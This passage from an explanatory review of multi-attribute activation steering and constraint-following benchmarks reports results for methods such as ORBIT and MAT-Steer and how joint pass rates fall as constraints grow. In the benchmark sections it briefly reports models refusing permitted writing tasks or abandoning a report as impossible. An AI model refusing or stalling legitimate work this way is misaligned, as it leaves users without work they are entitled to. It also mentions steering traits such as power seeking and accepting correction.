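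Suppose two attributes have orthogonal directions, and the activation's positions along them are −3 and −1. The weights are 3 and 1, and the rotation changes the positions to 3 and 1. If both positions were already positive, nothing would change.

Rotation has little effect when the part of the activation it can rotate is small, so ORBIT can also shift the activation slightly afterwards. The strength of this shift is the only number that needs tuning for each combination of attributes.

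Ghasemi and colleagues tested every combination of one, two or three attributes from a set of five tones and a set of five personality traits, including humour, empathy and deception. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each answer showed the requested attributes. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-3B, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Attributes at once | No steering | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
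|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| 2 tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| 3 tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| 1 trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| 2 traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| 3 traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Every tone appears equally often at each number of attributes, yet the average score without steering rises from 3.80 to 5.22, so the judging or the sample of questions must have differed between rows.

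ORBIT's advantage is large for personality traits and small for tones. The averages also don't show that some attributes got worse. When three tones were steered together, the tone with the worst change in score fell by 0.99 points on average, the same as with plain addition. Steering a single tone raised its score by 2.89 points.

The choice of pair matters as much as the number of attributes. When ORBIT steered toward both "concise" and "expert", whose vectors point in partly opposite directions, the "concise" score rose only from 5.75 to 6.38 and the "expert" score from 7.50 to 7.69. When it raised "casual" and lowered "expert", two changes that naturally go together, "casual" rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and "expert" fell from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100.

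Ghasemi and colleagues also retested MAT-Steer, and their results conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues. They tried to make Llama-3-8B's answers more helpful, more coherent and less wordy. MAT-Steer did slightly worse than no steering on all three. ORBIT left helpfulness almost unchanged, improved coherence from 3.68 to 3.76 on a scale from 0 to 4, and reduced wordiness from 2.71 to 2.50. As with K-Steering, the researchers had designed one of the competing methods, so an independent test would be more convincing.

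### Setting a position instead of pushing

With plain addition, an activation's final position depends on where it started. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (October 2026), Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues instead move every activation to a chosen position along the vector. If the target position is 2, an activation at 0.5 moves forward by 1.5, and one at 3 moves back by 1. The method needs contrasting examples but no trained helper.

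They first find the useful range of strengths for each vector. For the inclination to seek power, the effect levelled off below about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5. They *clip* the range at these two values and relabel them −1 and 1, so that a strength of 1 is the top of the useful range for every trait.

When vectors overlap, setting the position on one also shifts the position on the other, so the result depends on the order. Suppose "formal" and "expert" again have a cosine of 0.6, and an activation starts at 0 on both. Setting "formal" to 1 moves "expert" to 0.6. Setting "expert" to 1 then takes a push of 0.4, which moves "formal" to 1.24. In the reverse order, "expert" ends at 1.24 and "formal" at 1.

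Ogasawara and colleagues solve this by changing coordinates. They write the relevant part of the activation as a mixture $z_1u_1+z_2u_2$ of the two steering vectors and set the amounts $z_1$ and $z_2$ directly. Changing one amount doesn't change the other, so they can be set in either order. They call this *orthogonalizing*, but the vectors keep their original directions, so raising $z_1$ by 1 still adds $u_1$ and moves the activation 0.6 along $u_2$.

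They tested pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B Chat by measuring how much more the model favoured the answer that matched a trait. *Sensitivity* is the amount by which this score varied as they changed the strength of the other trait, so lower is better. These are averages over ten cases in which the vectors had cosines from 0.62 to 0.87:

| Method | Sensitivity to the other trait |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.508 |
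| Setting positions, measured trait set before the other | 0.975 |
| Setting positions, measured trait set after the other | 0.355 |
| Setting positions, orthogonalized | 0.827 |

Orthogonalizing nearly halves the interference compared with plain addition. But the two rows without it average 0.665, so its advantage is more consistent interference between the traits, not less interference overall. Setting positions also accounts for most of the gain in control. With the other trait at −1, setting positions widened the measured trait's range from 1.55 under plain addition to 3.22, and orthogonalizing added nothing. With the other trait at 1, setting positions widened the range from 1.79 to 3.04, and orthogonalizing raised it to 3.51.

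A test with three traits points the same way. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the questions came from the same three collections that Nguyen and colleagues used:

| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Plain addition, full range | 48.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Plain addition, clipped range | 59.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
| Setting positions | 72.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
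| Setting positions, orthogonalized | 69.5% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

Plain addition made the answers worse, and clipping the range reversed much of that decline. Setting positions improved all three traits, but orthogonalizing reduced the improvement. The figures don't show whether this method beats MAT-Steer, because Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the earlier data split, and their unsteered model already scored 89.0% on toxicity, compared with 48.1% in the MAT-Steer experiments.

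### Do orthogonal vectors give independent control?

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be orthogonal to be combined. The cosine similarities between their language and conciseness vectors were close to zero in most layers but slightly positive in the later ones, especially for languages that take more tokens to write. They suggest that this overlap explains the uneven results of combining the two vectors. However, they added both vectors at earlier layers, where the overlap was smaller.

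A cosine near zero between two attributes' directions is also weak evidence that the attributes are separate. In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so we should expect almost any two unrelated directions to be nearly orthogonal, whatever the model does with them.

If two steering vectors are orthogonal, adding one is guaranteed not to move the activation along the other, but only at the layer where it is added. Later layers are non-linear and can mix the two. Suppose a later unit outputs 0 until the sum of the activation's positions along the two vectors exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If both positions start at 0, a push of 1 along either vector alone leaves the output at 0, while pushes of 1 along both raise it to 1, even though the vectors are orthogonal.

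The results of Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that such interactions matter. These are their figures for the inclination to seek wealth when they steered a second trait by plain addition:

| Second trait | Cosine with wealth seeking | Sensitivity of wealth seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.73 | 0.776 |
| Cooperating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.757 |
| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.586 |
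| Myopia | 0.03 | 0.571 |

The sensitivity for myopia is still about three-quarters of the sensitivity for power, but it should be almost zero if overlap were the only cause. Some of this sensitivity may come from strong steering that disrupts the answers in general, because the test went up to twice the usual strength.

The examples used to build a vector can also mix attributes. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model warmer but less sycophantic, as a user might want from a therapy chatbot. Without steering, the model scored 61.5 for warmth and 85.0 for sycophancy. Simply adding both vectors reduced sycophancy to 51.5 but also lowered warmth to 30.0. Their orthogonalized method kept sycophancy at 51.5 and raised warmth to 43.0, still well below the unsteered score. The examples contained few texts that were warm without being sycophantic, so the difference between the averages couldn't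 cleanly separate the two attributes, and rotating the vectors afterward can't recover a distinction missing from the examples.

Stolfo and colleagues had a similar problem with single words. They built a vector from prompts with an instruction not to use a certain word, but adding the vector to the model's activations made the word more likely. The vector apparently captured the mention of the word more than the instruction to avoid it. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better.

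Even if the directions were perfectly separate, the attributes would still be linked in the text itself. For example, shortening a summary affects its density of names.

### Exact targets and larger combinations

A control strength is not a target value. Stolfo and colleagues asked Phi-3 for a movie plot and increased the strength of a conciseness vector:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
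| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The text gets shorter, but nothing in the vector corresponds to 60 words. A strength between 20 and 40 might produce that length here, but another request would probably need a different strength. Setting a position along the vector has the same limitation, because the position describes an activation, not a word count.

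Steering can still help a model meet a length target stated in the prompt. When Stolfo and colleagues set maximum lengths of one to five sentences, adding the conciseness vector at a strength of 20 improved compliance at every limit. They also report positive results for exact lengths. None of the steering experiments described here set a target for extractiveness or specificity, and adding a constant vector can't track the running totals needed to control these attributes.

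Topic is better suited to steering through activations. Stolfo and colleagues built vectors that made models use particular words more often, with only 20 examples for each vector. A vector for "what the finance director said" would be harder to build, because it would have to separate one speaker's statements from everyone else's in a transcript new to the model.

Most of the evidence concerns two or three attributes. Van der Weij and colleagues tried to control five behaviours and controlled two reliably. Nguyen and colleagues used MAT-Steer to steer toward five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and a judge preferred its answers to those of the best earlier steering method 55.8% of the time. But the comparison used average scores, which can hide a loss in one quality.

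When steering Llama-3.1-8B toward all five tones at once, ORBIT averaged 4.90 out of 10, compared with 4.58 for plain addition, but its text was less coherent. Ghasemi and colleagues also report a "joint success rate", but this is the share of individual attributes that improved. None of these experiments measured how often one text showed all five attributes.

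## What happens as the number of constraints grows?

Tests of plain prompts give better evidence than the steering experiments about whether an output can meet all the constraints at once, because researchers can add constraints one at a time and check them all in the same output.

Some decline is inevitable. As in the rejection-sampling example, $k$ independent constraints that each hold with probability $p$ all hold together with probability $p^k$:

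| Pass rate for each constraint | 3 constraints | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% | 7% |

If failures are independent and equally likely for each constraint, a model must meet each of five constraints about 98% of the time to meet all five 90% of the time. The actual rate of meeting all five can be lower if the constraints are harder to meet together, or higher if failures tend to occur in the same outputs.

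### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva built a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation to measure this decline. Each prompt asks for a short text with 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. For example, a prompt might ask for an essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, uses the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and avoids words of more than eight letters. One program checks every constraint, and another rejects combinations that are impossible to satisfy, such as a five-sentence acrostic in a text of three sentences. The second program rejects about 32% of random combinations of 4 constraints and 98% of those with 12.

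Averaged over 15 models, the per-constraint pass rate closely follows

$$\text{per-constraint}(k)=72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint cuts the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The joint pass rate falls much faster. It starts at 70.7% with one constraint and drops to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

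The models differ widely in how many constraints they can handle:

| Model | Number of constraints at which the joint pass rate first falls below 50% |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3 235B, three Llama models | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models therefore fall below 50% by three constraints, and 13 by four.

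Test conditions account for some of these differences. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, but Claude 4.7 Opus could write 16,384. It ranked second with that limit and tenth with the smaller one. The checking program also looked for the answer between two tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole response, including any working notes, which could break a constraint that the answer itself met. The scores of these three models therefore probably understate what they can do.

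### Exact counts fail first

Structural constraints limit things like the number of words, sentences or paragraphs in a text, while lexical constraints limit which words and letters appear in it. Each added constraint lowers the pass rate of structural constraints by about 7.3% of what it is when they are used alone, and that of lexical constraints by about 3.6%.

The pass rates over all prompts show how much the type of constraint matters:

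| Constraint | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 90% |
| Include given words | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 54% |
| Never use a word twice | 28% |
| Write an exact number of words | 15% or less |

The targets for exact word counts were between 40 and 60 words. A 48-word text would fail a target of 50, but Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses, which would be 0.96 in this case. As more constraints were added, compliance tended to fall fastest for those with the largest gap between partial credit and pass rate. She concludes that models understand these constraints but can't keep to them throughout the text. This fits the trouble models have with running counts, though the gap also depends on how much partial credit each checking program gives.

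Length, extractiveness and specificity depend on exact counts, so they resemble the constraints that fail most often. The benchmark leaves out topic, tone and other aspects of meaning because no program can judge them reliably.

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts whose constraints can't all be met, to find out which ones models drop. When a prompt banned a letter but required words that contain it, models included the words 73% to 100% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. When a prompt had too many constraints to satisfy together, models still avoided a forbidden word in at least 90% of cases but hit an exact word count in only 2% to 7%. So when a request has too many constraints, length is likely to be one of the first that models miss.

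The ranking of constraint types is less certain than the overall decline. In an earlier version of the study, with 30 constraint types and 14 models, Vasileva found that relational constraints, which involve reasoning about how several items relate, declined fastest, and that the per-constraint rate levelled off at about 16%. In the later version, with 36 types and 15 models, structural constraints declined faster than lexical ones, and the average curve did not level off in this way.

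### Are the failures independent?

The pooled figures seem to contradict Vasileva's argument that a model's failures on different constraints are nearly independent, which would make the joint pass rate roughly the product of the single rates. At eight constraints, the per-constraint pass rate is about 41%, so independence would give a joint rate of about 0.08%. The actual joint rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

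Averaging over unequal models can produce such a gap even if each model's failures are independent. Suppose one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another 2% of the time, for an average of 41%. With eight constraints, the better model meets all eight on 16.8% of prompts and the weaker one on almost none, so their average joint rate is 8.4%.

The same calculation for the 15 real models, using each model's own per-constraint rate at eight constraints, gives an average of 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. Differences between models therefore explain part of the gap, but the actual rate is still almost four times as high.

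Differences between constraints can also widen the gap, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose models meet half of all constraints 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If prompts combine two constraints at random, the joint rate averages 25%, the same as for two constraints at 50%. If easy constraints appear only with easy ones and hard with hard, the average rises to 41%. The benchmark's combinations aren't fully random, because the compatibility check rejects 82% of candidate combinations at eight constraints. Vasileva's results don't show how much this groups easy constraints together.

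A better test is to measure how pairs of constraints correlate within one model. Vasileva used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always match. She computed it separately for each model and took the median across models. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were between −0.05 and 0.05. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, an acrostic on a five-letter word needs five sentences, so a text with four sentences fails both the acrostic and the sentence-count constraint.

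These correlations are weak, but eight constraints form 28 pairs, and the effects add up. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model this, lets the pass rate vary from prompt to prompt. With an average pass rate of 41% and a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, it predicts that all eight constraints are met 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.08% if they were independent. Applying it to each of the 15 models' own pass rates gives an average of about 2.7%, still less than half the actual figure.

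Single models also beat the prediction from independence:

| Model | Constraints | Per-constraint pass rate | Product of the rates | Actual joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8% | 40% | At least 50% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 80.2% | 33% | At least 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7% | 37% | At least 50% |

One likely reason is that some failures break most of a response's constraints at once. Refusals do this, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the solvable prompts they failed. Running out of tokens or leaving out the answer tags has a similar effect. When the same number of broken constraints is concentrated in fewer responses, more responses satisfy every constraint.

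Vasileva also reports that joint success with a single constraint is 26 points higher than she predicted by assuming that constraints are independent. That can't be a real effect, because independence is irrelevant when there is only one constraint. The prediction appears to use pass rates averaged over prompts with any number of constraints, which are too low for prompts with few constraints.

### Harder in company

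Constraints can make each other harder to meet even when pairs of them are only weakly correlated. GPT-5.5 meets a single constraint 98.4% of the time. If that rate held for each of eight constraints, the product of the rates would be 88%. But its per-constraint rate drops to 80.2%, which gives a product of 17%. Most of the decline in this product comes from each constraint becoming harder to meet, and only a small part from multiplying more rates. For Llama 3.1 405B, most of the decline comes from multiplication. It meets only 62.4% of single constraints, so multiplication alone would reduce its joint rate for eight constraints to 2.3%.

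Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) measured this effect more directly in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave each of 216 writing tasks between one and ten compatible instructions, so that only the number of instructions changed. They then predicted how often six models would follow all the instructions in a prompt by multiplying the pass rates for the individual instructions. At ten instructions, these predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when the individual rates came from prompts with one instruction, but by only 2 points when they came from prompts with ten. Multiplication therefore gives accurate predictions only if the individual rates already reflect the effect of having many instructions in the prompt.

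In an extreme case from their coding tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a line-length limit 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97% when that limit was the only style rule. With five other rules, the rates fell to 20% and 2%.

Harada and colleagues also forecast joint success with a logistic regression that uses only the number of instructions. When trained on prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted the rate for ten with an average error of 3 points. The error was 15 points when the training prompts had only up to five, so extrapolating from short prompts is risky.

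*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which combines up to 20 instructions from a set of 24, attributes the decline to interference between instructions. This conflicts with Vasileva's account less than it seems to, because the total load can make each instruction harder to follow even if no particular pair clashes. The paper also tests a remedy in which a model rewrites the prompt to group related instructions, merge duplicates and state which instruction takes precedence in a conflict. This helped weak models a lot, but it made no difference to strong ones or harmed them.

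### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways to raise the joint pass rate, each on three models.

She asked models to write a plan before the text, but this didn't help compared with a control that had the same token limit. The per-constraint rate declined almost as fast with a plan as without one. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan, falling below 50% at seven constraints instead of eight. A larger token limit had more effect than planning, and on its own it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five.

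For self-correction, each model reread and revised its answer. This raised the joint pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but not for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.5's threshold moved from seven constraints to eight. The models had to find their own mistakes, which is harder than revising in PACO, where a program measures each draft.

The last method drew five answers and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. This raised the threshold by one or two constraints, for example from three to five for Claude 4.6 Opus. At the number of constraints where it helped most, it raised the joint pass rate by 22 to 24 points, but the gain would have been 51 to 54 points if the five answers had failed independently of one another. The answers were nearly always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

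### Constraints spread over a conversation

People often add requirements as a conversation goes on. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on this. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 conversations of four to ten user messages with one to three constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. A program checks whether the final answer meets all of them. To ensure every task was possible, the researchers kept only conversations in which a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) met all the constraints in at least one of eight attempts.

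The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied everything in only 48.4% of the conversations, and the models averaged 25.1%. This joint rate averaged 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. These constraints are hard to satisfy even alone, so the joint rate can be low with only a few of them.

Unlike Vasileva and Harada and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found no decline in the per-constraint rate, which stayed between 33% and 40%. This may be due to their filter. If three constraints make each other much harder to satisfy, a strong model is less likely to succeed in eight attempts, so the filter is more likely to remove the task. The remaining combinations are probably easier than random ones.

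Conversation length had no detectable effect. Models met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. This may not hold for much longer conversations. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 50-turn test in which accuracy fell over the conversation by more than 11% when models had one constraint and by more than 38% when they had several.

Reasoning helped considerably:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
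|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% (off) | 28.0% (on) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% (off) | 37.6% (on) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% (low) | 23.1% (high) |

By comparison, moving from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 without reasoning added only about 7 points. The two Qwen models wrote 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per answer with reasoning and about 700 without. In Senthil Kumar's tests on IFEval, reasoning slightly lowered the joint pass rate. Reasoning may catch more errors on ComplexIF because its constraints are harder and more exact. In the main comparison, the proprietary models used reasoning and most of the open ones didn't, which probably accounts for some of the gap between them.

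The second part of ComplexIF tests requirements about meaning, such as keeping to a tone or persona. Its 1,471 tasks have an average of 6.8 requirements, and other models judge the answers. Models met 90.6% of individual requirements, but they met every requirement in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model. With 15 to 20 requirements, that rate averaged 28.3%. Topic and speaker are closer to requirements about meaning, and length is closer to the ones a program checks, so a summary with all five attributes is more likely to fail on the numerical ones.

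Claude Opus 4.6 came first in this part. It had also written the tasks, made the attempts used to decide which tasks to keep, and served as one of the three judges, so its lead is weak evidence that it is the best model for such requests.

### When a model does the grading

The choice of judge can change the results as much as the choice of model. When Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same answers, a model's joint score varied by 7.1 points on average between graders. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so these scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute pass rates.

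Judges can also hide the decline. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of a checking program:

| Instructions | Joint pass rate by the program | Joint pass rate by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

Going from five instructions to ten lowered the score by 36 points when a program did the scoring, but by only 16 when GPT-4o did. A judge that misses failures inflates the score more when there are more failures.

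### Hundreds or thousands of keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

The decline differed between models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the strongest models as performing stably and then dropping sharply. According to Kutomanov, other models declined steadily from the start or lost most of their accuracy early. With many constraints, most errors were omissions. At around 150 to 200 keywords, models were noticeably more likely to miss words near the end of the list, but with much longer lists the omissions were spread evenly.

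Newer models have surpassed these results. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 article by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reports that current models reached 100% with 500 keywords. Arize then extended the test to a vocabulary of 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

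Some failures had little to do with keeping track of keywords. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole token limit on reasoning and wrote no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that a coherent report couldn't contain so many required words.

These rates are per constraint. At 99%, a report with 5,000 required words is missing about 50 of them on average, so few reports would be complete unless the omissions were concentrated in a small number of reports.

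The number of constraints is a poor guide to difficulty unless their type is also known. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 met 99% of 5,000 keyword constraints but only 83.8% of the constraints in Vasileva's seven-constraint prompts. A model can add a missing keyword in any later sentence, and adding one rarely makes another harder to include, whereas an exact word count depends on the whole text, so any later change can break it.

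### The newest models

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested some later models in October 2026. In most of their tasks, a model writes a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section, such as writing the section on history in German. In the others, there is no outline and every constraint applies to the whole document. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are weighted averages of the constraints met:

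| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse with constraints on the whole document than with constraints on individual sections, even though the whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints. Adding constraints to other sections barely affected how well these models met the ones in a given section. Dividing a long document into parts with their own requirements may therefore make a long list of constraints manageable. This helps less with a short summary, where all five attributes apply to the whole text.

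The whole-document scores call for some caution, because GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, matched GPT-5.5. A model judged whether many of the constraints were met, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1). Goldstein and colleagues also report average scores instead of joint pass rates, so their results don't show how often these models met every constraint.

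None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The thresholds in Vasileva's benchmark may already be out of date for such models, since the joint rate fell below 50% at two constraints for GPT-5.2 but at seven for GPT-5.5.

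## Why does changing one attribute change the others?

Each constraint is harder to meet when a request has several, partly because an edit that improves one attribute often changes another. This can happen for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: the targets are impossible to meet together, the measures share a quantity such as word count, or the model has learned to change the two attributes together.

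### Targets that cannot hold together

Suppose a user wants a summary that uses only words from the transcript and includes the word "austerity", which nobody said in the meeting. No summary can do both, so the user has to relax one of the targets.

Vasileva's impossible prompts, such as those that banned a letter but required words containing it, are of this kind.

Most conflicts between instructions are "soft" rather than absolute. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) estimates soft conflicts for each pair of instructions, starting from the number of responses that break at least one of the two. Compliance declines as lists of instructions get longer, and the paper attributes part of this decline to the conflicts that longer lists bring. But the number of responses that break an instruction also rises when one of the pair is hard to follow on its own, so a high number doesn't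 prove that the two conflict.

### Measures that share a quantity

In the 40-word summary used earlier to explain scoring, 34 words occur in the source and 6 don't. The summary contains 4 named entities. Its targets are 30 words, 90% extractiveness and 15% specificity.

Cutting ten words fixes the length. If all four names stay, specificity rises from 10% to 13.3% (4/30), although nobody has added a name. Extractiveness depends on which words go. If the names come from the source, these are some of the possible results:

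| New words cut | Copied words cut | Extractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24/30 = 80% |
| 1 | 9 | 25/30 = 83% |
| 3 | 7 | 27/30 = 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 30/30 = 100% |

Shortening a summary keeps its extractiveness the same only if the deleted words have the same mix of copied and new words as the whole summary. To keep extractiveness at 85%, a ten-word cut would have to remove 8.5 copied words and 1.5 new ones. Since a cut removes whole words, any ten-word cut changes extractiveness at least slightly.

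The summary can meet its targets despite this coupling. Cutting three new words and seven copied ones gives exactly 30 words and 90% extractiveness, and brings specificity within two points of its target. But the instruction "shorten this" doesn't specify which words to cut, so a model given only that instruction may make a different cut.

Shared quantities also explain some of the correlated failures in Vasileva's benchmark. The average absolute correlation was 0.113 for pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature and 0.058 for other pairs. Grouping the constraints by general type, such as structural or numerical, made no significant difference.

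### Side effects in four dimensions

Attributes can also move together even when the targets are compatible and the measures can change separately. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, studied this by asking models to rewrite texts and using formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs:

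$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The formality score depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. A writer can therefore change a text's formality and its reading difficulty separately. For example, splitting long sentences makes a text easier to read but barely affects its formality.

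Chang and colleagues rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1 across the middle 95% of values in 8,303 texts. For reading difficulty, this range covers grades 2.8 to 12.9. The main test paired 64 texts (news articles, Reddit posts, novel excerpts and television recaps) with 32 goals each, for 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keep the fourth the same.

The prompts described these changes in words, such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and told the model not to change anything else. Because "slightly" is vague, the researchers sorted the targets and results into the same broad bands before scoring them.

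The scores treat each text as a point with one coordinate per attribute. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the target and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The *steering error* is the distance from the rewrite to the target, $\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert$. Chang and colleagues split the error vector $z^*-\hat z$ into a part along the requested direction ($\parallel$) and a part at right angles to it ($\perp$):

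$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert(z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}\qquad\qquad\text{orthogonality}=\frac{\lVert(z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert\hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures whether the text changed by the wrong amount. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the total change, so 0 is best and 1 means that the whole change was a side effect.

Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and a user wants difficulty at 0.8 with no change in formality. The rewrite reaches 0.7 on both. It misses by 0.1 on difficulty and 0.3 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is the 0.1 miss on difficulty divided by the requested change of 0.4, or 0.25. The text moved 0.3 on each attribute, a total distance of 0.42. Orthogonality is the unrequested 0.3 change in formality divided by that distance, or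 0.71.

With Llama3.3-70B, the median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute values at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but barely better at avoiding side effects. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, for Llama3.3-70B, which means that the typical rewrite changed the text about as much in other directions as in the requested one.

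Sideways movement can also come from making the requested changes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality, and only the difficulty rises. No other attribute has changed, yet orthogonality is again 0.71. The main test requested three changes at a time, so this probably accounts for part of the score.

The results for difficulty and formality are clearer evidence of side effects. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request moved both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, for example toward harder but less formal text. Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families had the same problem.

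In one example, Llama3.1-8B had to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal but easier to read. Its version began "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". Replacing pronouns with nouns made the post more formal, but the average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which raises the reading level by about seven grades.

### Where the habit comes from

Difficult texts are often formal, so a model could learn to treat difficulty and formality as one style. Chang and colleagues checked whether the coupling simply carried over from the texts they supplied. They compared the correlations between attributes in those texts with the correlations that remained in the rewrites after accounting for the original text and the request. Many correlations that were positive in the supplied texts were negative in the rewrites after this adjustment.

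They conclude that the model itself adds some of the coupling. The change of sign also means that the model isn't just reproducing the associations in the supplied texts, although it may have learned different ones from its much larger training data.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that tried to stop a model from learning one formatting habit, such as using bold text, emoji or tables, and measured the effect on the others. Some methods reduced them all. For example, filtering the training data with a simple classifier for one format in effect filtered out heavy formatting in general. Methods that used narrower features of the model's activations affected the other formats less. This suggests that models can learn related attributes together, at least for formatting.

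### Can prompting, sampling or training remove side effects?

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts with Llama3.1-8B. Giving specific editing advice and dropping the instruction to leave everything else unchanged lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt, though some reduced it slightly.

Best-of-N, which here kept the rewrite with the smallest steering error, worked better. With four rewrites, the 8B model's median error was 0.404, lower than any model's with a single attempt. So the 8B model can produce better rewrites, but it seldom does on the first try.

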